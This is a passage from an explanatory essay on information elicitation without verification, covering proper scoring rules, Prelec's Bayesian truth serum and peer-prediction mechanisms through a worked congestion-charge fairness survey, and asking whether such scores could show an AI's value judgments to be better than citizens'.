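# Scoring value judgments that have no answer key: peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and later approval

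## What does it mean to score an answer that nobody can check?

Information elicitation without verification is the study of how to reward people for good answers when nobody can check them. The problem arises when survey researchers ask about private habits, when students in online courses grade one another, and when forecasters look fifty years ahead. Drazen Prelec published the best-known solution, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. It rewards answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such mechanisms, nearly all of which use other people's answers in place of the missing answer key. A different proposal, delayed endorsement, is to check whether citizens approve of a judgment later, once they have had time, information or experience.

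Both ideas are appealing for questions of political value, such as whether a policy is fair, but it is unclear whether either could show that an AI system answers such questions better than citizens do. The scores might only reward respondents for reporting what they expect others to report instead of their own best judgment.

### With an answer key

Consider a city council deciding whether to introduce a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. The council asks a transport engineer how likely it is that traffic in the centre will be at least a tenth lower one year after the charge begins. A year later somebody counts the cars. The count is ground truth, an independent record of the right answer, and the council can mark the engineer's report against it. (A report is simply the answer she gives, which may differ from what she believes.)

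If the council pays her, in euros, the probability she gave to whatever happened, she can expect to earn more by exaggerating. Suppose she believes the chance is 0.7 and states a chance of q. Her expected payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which rises with q, so she does best by claiming certainty. An honest 0.7 earns 58 cents on average, while a false 1.0 earns 70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that this linear score, despite its intuitive appeal, fails in the same way for forecasts of continuous quantities.

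The logarithmic score repairs the fault. The engineer receives ln q if traffic falls and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Both numbers are negative or zero, so the best possible score is zero, and her expected score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q):

| Probability she states | Expected score if she believes 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | −0.632 |
| 0.70 | −0.611 |
| 0.80 | −0.639 |
| 0.90 | −0.765 |
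| 0.99 | −1.389 |

Honest reporting now gives her the highest expected score. If she reports 0.9 instead of 0.7, she gains about 0.25 when traffic falls but loses about 1.10 when it does not, which she believes has a 30% chance of happening, so exaggerating lowers her expected score. The same is true for any belief p. If she reports q, the slope of her expected score is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so that point is the maximum.

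A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability he or she believes. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. They credit the logarithmic version to I. J. Good in 1952.

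Proper scores give the engineer a reason to be honest and, averaged over many forecasts, let the council compare her with a rival. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening on each of many occasions, and one forecaster always says 1 per cent while another always says 25. Brier's rule, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, puts the 1 per cent forecaster ahead. The logarithmic rule puts the 25 per cent forecaster ahead, because it very heavily penalises near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. So even with a complete answer key, which forecaster counts as better depends partly on which mistakes one minds most.

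### Without one

An answer that nobody has checked yet may still be checkable. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty as long as there is some chance of a check. For example, a funder could elicit honest opinions on whether ten studies would replicate if the respondents knew that somebody might rerun at least one. The difficulty begins when no check will come, or when it will come too late to matter. That happens in at least three ways, and the congestion charge has examples of each.

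Some questions are about private facts, such as how often a resident drives into the centre or whether they would vote for the charge. There is a right answer for each resident, but only that resident knows it. Weaver and Prelec (2013) observe in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that a pollster who knew everybody's correct answer would have no reason to run the poll.

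Other answers concern facts that nobody observes, or that nobody observes in time. The council can count cars after the charge begins, but not the cars that would have come without it. So it can check that traffic fell but, strictly, not that the charge caused the fall. Lehmann lists the effects of the policy not chosen among the standard cases, along with long-term forecasts that come true or false after the forecasters have died. He adds a case in which the truth does come out but prevents the reward, as when someone correctly predicts the bankruptcy of the firm that would have paid their bonus.

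Evaluative questions are about what is good, fair or right, such as whether the charge is fair. A flat fee takes a larger share of a cleaner's wage than of a surgeon's, but the revenue might pay for the cleaner's bus, and families on the main roads would breathe less exhaust. Two residents could agree on all of this, and on every traffic count for the next thirty years, and still disagree about whether the charge is fair, so no future observation would settle the question for them. Lehmann's classification depends on who can observe the information and when. It assumes there is something to observe, so judgments of fairness fit it badly.

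Fairness can't simply be put in a category of its own, though, because "is the charge fair?" can be read in two ways. *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) separates questions whose true answer varies from person to person (would you vote for this proposition?) from questions whose true answer is the same for everybody (is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?). If the question means "do you regard the charge as fair?", the answer is a private fact, and a tool built for private facts may work well on it. If it asks whether the charge really is fair, so that two people who give opposite answers cannot both be right, then the council learns from an honest survey what residents think, but not whether the charge is fair. Some philosophers would add that there is no fact to find on this second reading. Much of the confusion about scoring value judgments comes from mixing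 up the two readings, which makes it easy to mistake a mechanism's success on the personal one for success on the other.

### Other people's answers as a substitute

Without an answer key, the obvious alternative is to compare an answer with another answer. Three technical terms describe how that comparison could work.

A signal is what a respondent privately knows, perceives or believes about the question. For a question about fairness, the signal is usually the respondent's own opinion.

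A common prior is the assumption that all respondents start from the same probabilities and differ only in their signals (here, their own opinions). Suppose every resident first thinks two situations equally likely: either 70 per cent of the city finds the charge fair, or 30 per cent does. A resident who finds it fair can treat her own opinion as a sample of one. By Bayes' rule, her probability for the first situation rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and she now expects 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 per cent of the city to agree with her. Her neighbour, who finds the charge unfair, reasons in the same way and expects only 42 per cent to call it fair. The sixteen-point gap comes entirely from their different opinions. These mechanisms rely on such gaps, which make an honest answer statistically different from a dishonest one. The common prior is a strong assumption, and Weaver and Prelec themselves doubt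 that people hold any belief about the city's opinions that is not influenced by their own.

An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Suppose the council pays each resident one euro if her answer matches that of another resident drawn at random. If everybody else is honest, a resident who finds the charge fair expects a match 58 per cent of the time if she says so and 42 per cent of the time if she lies. A resident who finds it unfair faces the same odds for telling the truth and for lying. Honesty is therefore best for both, and this is a truthful equilibrium. But if everybody says "fair" whatever they think, every pair matches and everybody collects the full euro, which is more than they would expect from honesty. A lone dissenter would get nothing, so this is also an equilibrium, but an uninformative one.

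If the engineer forecasting traffic cared only about her average score, her best report was her true belief, whatever anyone else said. Waggoner and Chen (2013) proved in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that, without a way to check answers, no mechanism can make truthful reporting strictly the best policy unless the designer knows or can assume something about how the respondents' information is related. Even with such assumptions, almost every mechanism also has equilibria from which the designer learns nothing.

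### Honesty, information and superiority

Suppose the council gets past these problems and has a score for each resident's answer on fairness. A high score could show at least three different things, and people who discuss these mechanisms sometimes confuse them.

The score might show that the respondent honestly reported what he or she thinks. Weaver and Prelec use "truthful" to mean both honest and carefully considered. In theory, honest answers score best on average, but a low score does not prove that the respondent lied.

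A high score might show that the respondent is well informed. Honesty does not guarantee this, as an example from Goel, Reeves and Pennock's *Collective Revelation* (2009) shows. Alice and Bob each see two of three flipped coins, with one coin seen by both. Each truthfully reports one head and one tail, but nobody can tell from these reports whether the three coins show two heads and a tail or two tails and a head. Goel and colleagues also note that earlier peer-prediction work implicitly assumed that every respondent had the same amount of private information, so none could know more than another.

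A score might instead show that one judge is better than another. This is routine when the true answer is known, although Brier's rule and the logarithmic rule can disagree. When it isn't known, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) warns that a peer-prediction score measures how far a report correlates with other people's reports, not how good it is against the truth. The paper partly fixes this with a rule that ranks respondents on yes-or-no questions much as a proper score would, without using an answer key. For the rule to work, each respondent must have a noisy observation of one true answer, and the designer must know a little about how often each answer is the true one. Prelec attaches a similar condition to his own rule, whose scores rank people by the probability they assign to the truth if the distribution of opinions contains enough information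 to establish a single objectively true answer. That condition may well hold for a question about the capital of Pennsylvania, but people disagree about whether the fairness of a congestion charge has an objectively true answer at all.

Most of the mechanisms were designed to encourage honest reports. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, describe resistance to strategic reporting as the overwhelming concern of the theory, and they tested whether the scores also measured how good a report was. They studied peer grading, where students grade one another's work and a mechanism scores the graders. In simulations and on real grading data, most of the published mechanisms measured quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and those that did best were highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Adding a statistical model of how graders behave improved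 some of them on both counts. Peer grading is also a favorable case, since most people would accept that some homework is better than other homework.

The difference between an honest judge and a better one matters now because giving an AI system's value judgments more weight than people's own requires showing that they are better. AI systems have passed many tests that have answer keys, from exam questions to programming problems where the code either works or fails, but political questions of value have no key. A government that wanted to give an AI system's opinion of the congestion charge more weight than the residents' would have no test score to justify it, and a good record on traffic forecasts would not obviously carry over to fairness. Convincing a few specialists would not be enough either. The residents would need certification, meaning good public reason to believe that one judge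 is better than another. The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts on the grounds that such reasons are missing even if the better judges exist. Honest advice would still be useful, but the council would not know whether to overrule the residents because of it.

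## How does the Bayesian truth serum reward a sincere minority view?

Paying people to agree with one another gives anyone who expects to be in the minority a reason to lie. Suppose everyone in the city knows that the congestion charge is unpopular. Either 20 or 40 per cent of citizens think it fair, and the two cases seem equally likely beforehand. A citizen who thinks the charge fair counts her own opinion as evidence, which raises her probability for the 40 per cent case from one half to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. She therefore expects one third of the city to agree with her (2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 20 = 33.3 per cent). Under the one-euro matching payment, she expects to earn 33 cents by telling the truth and 67 cents by calling the charge unfair.

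A more sophisticated payment doesn't help if the council collects only answers. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, show that simple matching makes honesty an equilibrium when all respondents believe their own answer is the most common one. They then consider a weaker assumption, that people expect an answer to be more common if they hold it themselves than if they don't. This fits the minority citizen, since she expects 33.3 per cent to say "fair" while those who disagree with her, as shown below, expect 28.6 per cent. They prove that under this assumption alone, no payment based only on answers always makes honesty an equilibrium.

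Prelec's solution in 2004 was to ask a second question.

### Two questions and one formula

Each citizen says whether the charge is fair, and also predicts what percentage of citizens will give each answer. Her score is

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α · Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the answer she gave and x̄ₖ is the share of citizens who gave it. The term ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that citizens predicted for it, so its logarithm is the average of the logarithms of their predictions. In the second part, yⱼ is her own prediction for answer j, the sum runs over all possible answers, and α is a positive weight that the council chooses.

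The first part, the information score, is positive if her answer is more common than citizens collectively predicted and negative if it is less common. The second part, the prediction score, applies the logarithmic score from the traffic forecast to her prediction of everybody's answers, so she does best by predicting what she really expects. With very many respondents, no single person can noticeably change the shares, so her answer affects only the information score and her prediction affects only the prediction score.

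A citizen who thinks the charge unfair lowers his probability for the 40 per cent case to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or three sevenths, and so expects 28.6 per cent of citizens to call it fair. Supporters expect 33.3 per cent. If 40 per cent of the city are supporters and everyone answers honestly, the geometric mean of the predictions is 30.4 per cent. "Fair" is then more common than predicted, and it scores ln(0.400/0.304), about +0.27. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

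| | If 40% think it fair | If 20% think it fair |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share for "fair" (geometric mean) | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| Information score for "fair" | +0.27 | −0.39 |
| Predicted share for "unfair" (geometric mean) | 69.5% | 70.4% |
| Information score for "unfair" | −0.15 | +0.13 |

The supporter thinks there is a two-thirds chance that she is in the left column. Her expected score is therefore 2/3 × 0.27 − 1/3 × 0.39, about +0.05, if she answers honestly, and −2/3 × 0.15 + 1/3 × 0.13, about −0.06, if she joins the majority. Her opponent, who gives the left column a probability of only three sevenths, expects about +0.01 for saying "unfair" and −0.10 for saying "fair". Both do best by telling the truth, even though the supporter knows she is in the minority.

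The reward holds only in expectation. If just 20 per cent of people turn out to support the charge, an honest supporter scores −0.39, the lowest score in the table. The serum rewards a minority that is larger than people predicted and penalises one that is smaller, even though its members are equally sincere in both cases.

### Why honesty has the higher expected score

The supporter expects 33.3 per cent of the city to say "fair". She also knows that most of her neighbours are opponents who will predict less than that, so she expects the average prediction to be about 30.2 per cent. She therefore expects her view to be more common than predicted. Her opponent likewise expects 71.4 per cent to say "unfair" and an average prediction of 70.1 per cent. They can't both be right about the city, but each has a reason to report honestly.

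That isn't yet a proof, because the score uses logarithms and the argument used ordinary averages. The proof rests on a way of rewriting the information score. Pick any other citizen, say Ben, and compare the actual share of answer k with the share Ben predicted. By Bayes' rule,

(actual share of k) / (Ben's prediction for k) = P(actual split | Ben's opinion and one more k) / P(actual split | Ben's opinion)

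where "actual split" means the true division of opinion in the city. The right-hand side compares how probable Ben would find the true division after hearing of one more person who holds k with how probable he finds it now. The information score is the average logarithm of this ratio over all citizens. An answer scores well, then, if hearing it would have moved other people closer to the truth about how opinion is divided.

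In the 40 per cent case, hearing of one more supporter would raise a supporter's probability for that case from 0.67 to 0.80, a factor of 1.2, and an opponent's from 0.43 to 0.60, a factor of 1.4. The average logarithm of these factors over the city is 0.4 ln 1.2 + 0.6 ln 1.4 = 0.27, as in the table.

The supporter, Anna, can't change Ben's present probability with her answer, so only the probability after the news matters to her choice. That part is an ordinary logarithmic score on the belief of somebody who knows Ben's opinion and one opinion of type k. If Anna knew Ben's opinion, her own belief would be exactly this one, with k set to her real opinion. The logarithmic score is proper, so presenting any other belief as hers would lower her expected score. This holds whoever Ben is and whatever he thinks, so honesty also gives her the highest expected score on average.

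### What the theorem requires

Prelec's theorem is that honest answers and honest predictions form a strict equilibrium, so anyone who misreports while the others are honest expects a lower score. The theorem assumes that respondents share a common prior, though the council does not have to know it, because the predictions supply the missing information. It also assumes an unlimited number of respondents who maximise their expected score, and whose opinions are independent of one another given the overall division of opinion. Respondents with different opinions must also make different predictions.

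The serum needs some uncertainty about public opinion, and on heavily polled questions there may be little of it left. Suppose a reliable newspaper poll had already established that exactly 40 per cent think the charge fair. People's own opinions would then tell them nothing new about what others think, everybody would predict 40 per cent, and both answers would score ln 1, which is zero. An honest answer would therefore score no better than a lie.

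The assumption of a common prior may fail too, since people who disagree about values may well not share one. Respondents may also have outside motives. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) note in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* that the respondents in their model have no reason to lie and need only a positive reason to be honest. But a shopkeeper who wants the council to drop the charge has a reason to lie. In the example, the supporter gains only about 0.11 points from honesty, so the council would have to make points valuable enough to outweigh whatever she hopes to gain by distorting the poll.

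As with the matching payment, honesty is only one equilibrium among several. If everybody says "unfair" and predicts that 100 per cent will say so, everybody scores zero. A lone dissenter also scores zero under the usual convention for an answer that nobody else chose or predicted. She neither gains nor loses by dissenting, so this equilibrium isn't strict. Cvitanić and colleagues show that, in their setting, every strict equilibrium is either honest or a consistent relabelling of honesty, in which for example all supporters say "unfair", all opponents say "fair", and everyone predicts accordingly. The scores depend only on shares, not on what the answers mean, so the relabelled answers earn exactly the honest scores. People are unlikely to adopt such a code by accident, and Cvitanić and colleagues treat honesty as the natural equilibrium, but the scoring doesn't rule the code out.

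Lehmann criticizes the serum because some dishonest equilibria give scores at least as high as honesty does. Those scores depend on the weight α. At α = 1, all respondents' scores add up to zero in any equilibrium, so the city as a whole neither gains nor loses by colluding. When α is below 1, honesty gives a slightly higher average score than everybody saying "unfair", by about 0.01 points per person at α = 0.5 in the example. When α is above 1, the collusion gives a higher average score.

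On its own, the information score is never higher on average in a dishonest equilibrium than in the honest one. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) simplifies Prelec's proof of this by using Shannon mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Dishonest strategies cannot raise the average score because garbling the answers cannot make them reveal more about the division of opinion. The relabelled equilibrium ties with the honest one because swapping labels loses no information.

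### Small groups

A citizens' panel may have only twelve respondents. Prelec gave a second formula for finite groups and noted that his result also holds for groups that are large enough, but the required size depends on the prior, which the council doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, show that the result can fail with three people.

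In one example with three people, the world has two possible states. In the first, which has probability 0.7, each person has an 80 per cent chance of holding a favourable opinion. In the second, the chance is 10 per cent. A person with a favourable opinion expects each of the others to share it with probability 0.764. Assuming the other two are honest, her expected total score is −0.450 if she is honest too, and +0.298 if she reports an unfavourable opinion but still predicts the others' opinions honestly.

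The failure comes from how the formula counts reports. With three people, it compares her answer with the report of one other person at a time, and adds one imaginary report of each opinion to avoid a share of zero. The share of favourable opinions can therefore only be one third or two thirds. If the other person's report is favourable, the share is 0.667, but that person predicted 0.764. If it is unfavourable, the share is 0.333, but that person predicted 0.339. Either way, favourable opinions look less common than predicted and unfavourable ones more common, so the lie always gets the better information score.

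With unlimited respondents and the same prior, honesty again scores higher, at about +0.13 against −0.33 for dishonesty. Witkowski and Parkes give +0.19 and −0.24 because they let the share settle at the respondent's average expectation of 0.764, when it would settle at either 0.8 or 0.1. Cvitanić and colleagues add that no finite number of respondents is enough for honesty to win under every possible prior. In practice, people choose a number without a guarantee that it is enough. For example, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the infinite-population formula to groups of 64. It also keeps predictions slightly away from 0 and 100 per cent, because somebody who predicts that nobody will choose an answer receives an infinitely bad score if anybody does.

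Witkowski and Parkes's own mechanism, the robust Bayesian truth serum, works for yes-or-no questions in any group of three or more. It asks the same two questions but compares predictions instead of counting shares. Suppose the group is Anna, Ben and Clara, and the council is scoring Anna:

1. Take Ben's prediction y for the share who will say "fair".
2. If Anna says "fair", move the prediction up by δ, and if she says "unfair", move it down by δ, where δ is the smaller of y and 1 − y.
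3. Score the shifted prediction, y′, against Clara's answer. It earns 2y′ − y′² if Clara says "fair" and 1 − y′² if she doesn't.
4. Score Anna's own prediction against Clara's answer by the same rule, and add the two.

This is a quadratic scoring rule, a relative of Brier's. Someone who believes p but states y′ loses exactly (p − y′)² in expectation compared with stating p. Anna therefore wants the shifted prediction to land as close as possible to what she would believe if she knew Ben's opinion. If Ben is honest, his prediction always lies between the belief she would have as a supporter and the belief she would have as an opponent, so shifting it toward her real opinion always brings it closer to her belief than shifting it the other way.

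In the congestion charge example, if Ben is an opponent, he predicts 28.6 per cent support. Anna, a supporter, would expect 32 per cent if she knew he was an opponent. Her saying "fair" shifts his prediction up to 57.1 per cent, and her saying "unfair" shifts it down to 0. Both are poor forecasts, but 57.1 is closer to her belief, 25 points away rather than 32. Averaged over what Ben might think, saying "fair" earns her 0.705 and saying "unfair" earns 0.667. The total score always lies between 0 and 2, so nobody can end up owing the council money, which can happen under the original rule.

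Opinions vary by degree. Some people think the charge slightly unfair and others think it outrageous, and each has to decide where "unfair" begins. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses the robust version of the serum when opinions vary continuously but people can give only two answers. Equilibria then exist only at particular cut-off points, which depend on how opinions are distributed. These may not be where the council meant to draw the line between fair and unfair.

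Radanovic and Faltings prove that, with three or more possible answers, no payment with separate information and prediction scores can make honesty an equilibrium for every possible set of beliefs. Their own rule relies on the assumption introduced earlier, that people think an answer more common if they hold it themselves. It pays Anna only if her answer matches Ben's, and the payment is 1 divided by the share Ben predicted for that answer, so matching on an unexpected answer pays more. Anna has a one in three chance of matching on "fair". An honest supporter of "fair" would have predicted a share of one third for it, so the match pays 3 and her expected payment is 1. Matching on "unfair" is twice as likely but pays only 1.4, so her expected payment is 0.93. The rule works for two people, though the payment can become very large when Ben predicts a tiny share.

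*Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) proposes a mechanism that drops the reward for surprise. Under a common prior, people with the same opinion make the same prediction. If Anna and Ben both say "unfair", but she predicts 33.3 per cent support and he predicts 28.6, at least one of them has misreported. The rule takes a point from Anna whenever her answer matches Ben's but their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. As a supporter, she would expect to lose two thirds of a point by joining the majority. She could avoid the penalty by changing her prediction too, but that would lower her prediction score. This version works for two people and any number of answers, and an adapted form handles answers on a continuous scale. With a fixed set of answers, it also works when people's starting beliefs differ somewhat, as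 long as people with the same opinion make more similar predictions than people with different opinions.

### Why the score is logarithmic

The small-group rules use quadratic scores and matching payments, so honesty alone does not require a logarithm. Cvitanić and colleagues ask what does.

An old result for a single forecaster is that only a logarithmic payment makes honesty optimal, provided there are at least three outcomes and her payment F depends only on the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes the probabilities pᵢ and states qᵢ, she maximises Σ pᵢF(qᵢ) while keeping the stated probabilities adding up to 1. At the best point, pᵢF′(qᵢ) must equal the same constant λ for every outcome. For honesty to be the best point, p·F′(p) must equal λ for every p, so F(p) must be λ ln p plus a constant. With only two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the other,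 and quadratic rules also make honesty optimal.

Cvitanić and colleagues apply this to a crowd, where the "outcome" is the actual division of opinion. They seek a rule that works for every common prior without the council knowing it. They require that, when everyone is honest, a respondent's score depends only on how common each opinion was expected to be and on the probabilities that people of each opinion gave to the actual division. They add a technical condition, roughly that a third group's beliefs do not affect how the gap between two groups' scores responds to those two groups' own beliefs. With some smoothness assumptions, the scores in the honest equilibrium must then be logarithmic. Without the technical condition, other formulas are possible, and they construct one for three groups by adding fourth-degree terms to the logarithm.

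A weaker result holds even then. The group that gave the higher probability to the actual division of answers always scores higher. If it scored lower in those cases, its members would gain by pretending to belong to the other group, and honesty would not be an equilibrium.

The congestion charge example matches this exactly. At α = 1, when 40 per cent think the charge fair, a supporter's total score is +0.27 and an opponent's is −0.18. The gap of 0.44 is ln(2/3) − ln(3/7), the logarithm of the probability the supporter gave to the 40 per cent case minus the logarithm of the probability the opponent gave to it.

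### What "truth" means here

The "truth" in "truth serum" is what a respondent actually thinks. The formula does not take into account the charge itself, who pays it or who breathes cleaner air. If the citizens answered a different question, and the same share of people chose each answer and made the same predictions, they would receive the same scores. Supporters who make the same prediction also score alike, whether they have read the transport study or adopted a relative's opinion.

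The score can change sign even if nobody's opinion about the charge changes. In the 40 per cent case, "fair" scores +0.27 because citizens predicted about 30 per cent. If they had all overestimated its support and predicted 45 per cent, it would have scored ln(0.40/0.45), or −0.12. The claim that a surprisingly popular answer is also more likely to be correct is separate, and Prelec and others have tested it mainly on questions with known answers.

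The ranking by probabilities identifies people who know how opinion is divided. Cvitanić and colleagues call this expertise, which is reasonable for an election poll or a market survey, because the pollster wants to learn how opinion is divided. They are more doubtful about a survey that asks economists whether inflation will exceed some level. An economist who is good at guessing how many colleagues will predict high inflation may not be good at predicting inflation. Similarly, a citizen could know exactly how the city divides over the charge without having thought much about whether it is fair.

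## How does peer prediction score one person's answer by another's?

The Bayesian truth serum asks for a prediction because the council does not know what supporters and opponents of the charge expect their neighbours to think. A council that did know could skip the question and fill in the prediction itself. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser worked out this method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004, published in *Management Science* in 2005) and named it peer prediction, a label researchers now use for the whole family. The paper's main examples are product reviews, journal refereeing and grant panels. In product reviews too, a reward for simple agreement would lead a buyer to hide a bad experience with a highly rated seller.

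Take the congestion charge again, with either 20 or 40 per cent of residents thinking it fair and both cases equally likely beforehand. The method has four steps:

1. The council works out from this prior what each kind of resident should expect. A supporter should see a 33.3 per cent chance that a random neighbour calls the charge fair, and an opponent a 28.6 per cent chance.
2. Anna says "fair" or "unfair", and nothing more.
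3. The council turns her answer into a forecast of what Ben will say. "Fair" becomes a forecast of 33.3 per cent, and "unfair" a forecast of 28.6 per cent.
4. The council scores that forecast against Ben's actual answer with a proper scoring rule, here the logarithmic one.

| Anna's score | If Ben says "fair" | If Ben says "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna says "fair" | ln 0.333 = −1.10 | ln 0.667 = −0.41 |
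| Anna says "unfair" | ln 0.286 = −1.25 | ln 0.714 = −0.34 |

Suppose Anna is a supporter and Ben is honest. If she says "fair", she expects a score of 1/3 × (−1.099) + 2/3 × (−0.405) = −0.637. If she says "unfair", she expects 1/3 × (−1.253) + 2/3 × (−0.336) = −0.642. An opponent expects −0.598 from honesty and −0.604 from lying. Both do best by telling the truth, even though the supporter will probably disagree with Ben. This is because the forecast the council attaches to her real opinion is the one she believes, and a proper rule gives that forecast the best expected score. She has to trust the council's arithmetic but doesn't have to calculate anything herself.

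The method works with as few as two people, as long as different opinions lead to different forecasts. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance and prove that it fails only by coincidence. But when the forecasts differ very little, so do the scores, and Anna gains only about 0.005 points by answering honestly. In Miller and colleagues' own example, buyers rate a product as good or bad, and the two forecasts are 71 and 54 per cent. A buyer there gains about 0.06 points by answering honestly, more than ten times as much, because one buyer's experience is much stronger evidence about the next buyer's than Anna's opinion is about Ben's.

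### What a small gain costs

Forming an opinion takes effort, so a resident might skip it. Miller and colleagues prove that the council can always multiply the scores by a number large enough to make the effort worthwhile, or to outweigh an outside interest such as a shopkeeper's. That number can be very large. In the example, a resident who says "unfair" without thinking expects a score of −0.6114, while one who thinks and answers honestly expects −0.6097 on average. If she values the effort of thinking at one euro, a point has to be worth about 620 euros. The payment to an honest opponent would then vary by nearly 570 euros depending on Ben's answer.

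Miller and colleagues suggest averaging each score over many peers to reduce the role of luck. The council can also balance its budget by charging each resident somebody else's score. Her own answer doesn't affect that score, so her incentives stay the same.

The method also depends on the council knowing what Anna expects. Suppose she thinks the charge fair but has heard most of her street complain about it, so she puts the chance of Ben saying "fair" at 22 per cent. The method treats her honest answer as a forecast of 33.3 per cent and a lie as a forecast of 28.6 per cent, which is closer to what she believes. Lying therefore raises her expected score by about 0.02 points, four times the advantage honesty had before. With these numbers, lying gives a supporter a higher expected score whenever she puts Ben's chance of saying "fair" below about 31 per cent.

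Miller and colleagues compare this to the yes-men in a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, who have their own view of a project and some idea of what the boss will think of it. No scoring rule can extract only their own view. The proposed remedy is to ask for the extra information separately, ideally before people form their opinions. On political questions, most people will have some idea of what others think, and they have often formed an opinion by the time they are asked.

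Miller and colleagues show how a review site can estimate the prior from its past ratings, even when raters have different tastes. They give a new kind of research grant that few people have applied for as an example where this fails. A council proposing its first congestion charge would similarly have little past data to use.

### When everybody says "unfair"

Suppose every resident says "unfair" whatever they think. The council still forecasts a 71.4 per cent chance that the peer of someone who says "unfair" will say the same. The peer always does, so everyone scores ln 0.714, about −0.34, compared with an average of −0.61 when everyone is honest. A lone resident who switched to "fair" would score −0.41, so this is a strict equilibrium, even though the answers give the council no information about residents' views. Everyone saying "fair" is also an equilibrium, but each resident then scores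 only −1.10.

Peer prediction in general can reward people for all giving the same answer, whatever they think. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) cites an earlier finding by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad" are both equilibria of Miller and colleagues' mechanism, and that at least one of them pays more than honesty. Jurca and Faltings later designed payments that leave honesty as the only equilibrium, but the designer must know the full prior and respondents must not randomise their answers. The robust version of the truth serum has a similar weakness. If everybody says "unfair" and predicts that nobody will say otherwise, everybody gets 2 points, the highest score possible.

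Balancing the budget removes the profit from collusion, since the residents as a group can't earn more than zero. Collusion is still an equilibrium, because a resident who stopped colluding while the others continued would lower her own score.

### Asking many questions

With one question, the council can't tell whether Anna and Ben agree because they have similar opinions or because both always say "unfair". With many questions it can, and it no longer needs to know the prior. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism was designed for workers who label images and students who grade each other's homework, with two possible answers to each question. Suppose the council asks about the fairness of many local measures. To score Anna's answer on the congestion charge, it does the following:

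1. It gives her a point if she and Ben agree about the charge.
2. It picks a measure that Anna judged and Ben didn't, say a cycle lane, and another that Ben judged and Anna didn't, say a parking fee.
3. It takes away a point if her answer on the cycle lane matches his answer on the parking fee.

If everybody always says "unfair", the point gained for agreeing cancels the point lost for matching across questions, and they all score zero. Answering by coin toss also earns zero on average. Now suppose each measure is independently and equally likely to have 20 or 40 per cent support. Two honest residents agree about the same measure 60 per cent of the time, and their answers on different measures match 58 per cent of the time, so honest residents earn 0.02 points on average.

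Each of Anna's answers counts once towards a reward and once towards a penalty, so she can consider them one at a time. She supports the charge. If she says "fair", she has a 33.3 per cent chance of matching Ben's answer on the charge and a 30 per cent chance of matching his answer on something else, for an expected gain of 0.033. If she says "unfair", the chances are 66.7 and 70 per cent, for an expected loss of 0.033. Being in the minority doesn't count against her, because the mechanism subtracts the agreement she would get just from sharing the common view.

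Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than the one where everybody makes an effort and answers honestly. The equilibrium where everybody reverses their real answers pays the same, but Dasgupta and Ghosh call it unnatural and risky. Blind answering is also an equilibrium, but it pays zero. It stops being one if there is any chance that a person's answers will be compared with those of a trusted judge who is honest and right more often than not. The council needn't know who the trusted judges are.

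These guarantees require the questions to be alike, and political questions often aren't. Suppose the council compares Anna's answer on the charge with Ben's answer on a new park, which 80 per cent of residents think fair. Saying "fair" about the charge earns her 0.33 − 0.80 = −0.47, and saying "unfair" earns 0.67 − 0.20 = +0.47, so she scores higher by lying. Or suppose that support for every measure rises and falls together with the city's mood. Anna's opinion of the charge is then as informative about Ben's view of the parking fee as about his view of the charge, and every answer earns zero, honest or not.

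The proof also assumes that people can't tell the questions apart before putting in the effort to judge them. That's reasonable for anonymous homework, but residents can read the name of a measure and could all copy the local newspaper's recommendation on it. If the newspaper rates half of the measures fair, residents' answers always match on the same measure and match across different measures half the time, which earns 0.5 per question, 25 times the honest score. Nobody gains by deviating, and the council learns only the newspaper's recommendations.

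Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each question has a right answer that nobody can observe, and that a person who tries will find it more often than not. They contrast this setting with those of the truth serum and Miller and colleagues' method, which work even when there may be no right answer. In the fairness example, the calculation only requires people's opinions on the same measure to be positively correlated. So the mechanism can reward sincerity even when there is no right answer, but the score then doesn't measure accuracy.

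### Three answers, and scores as information

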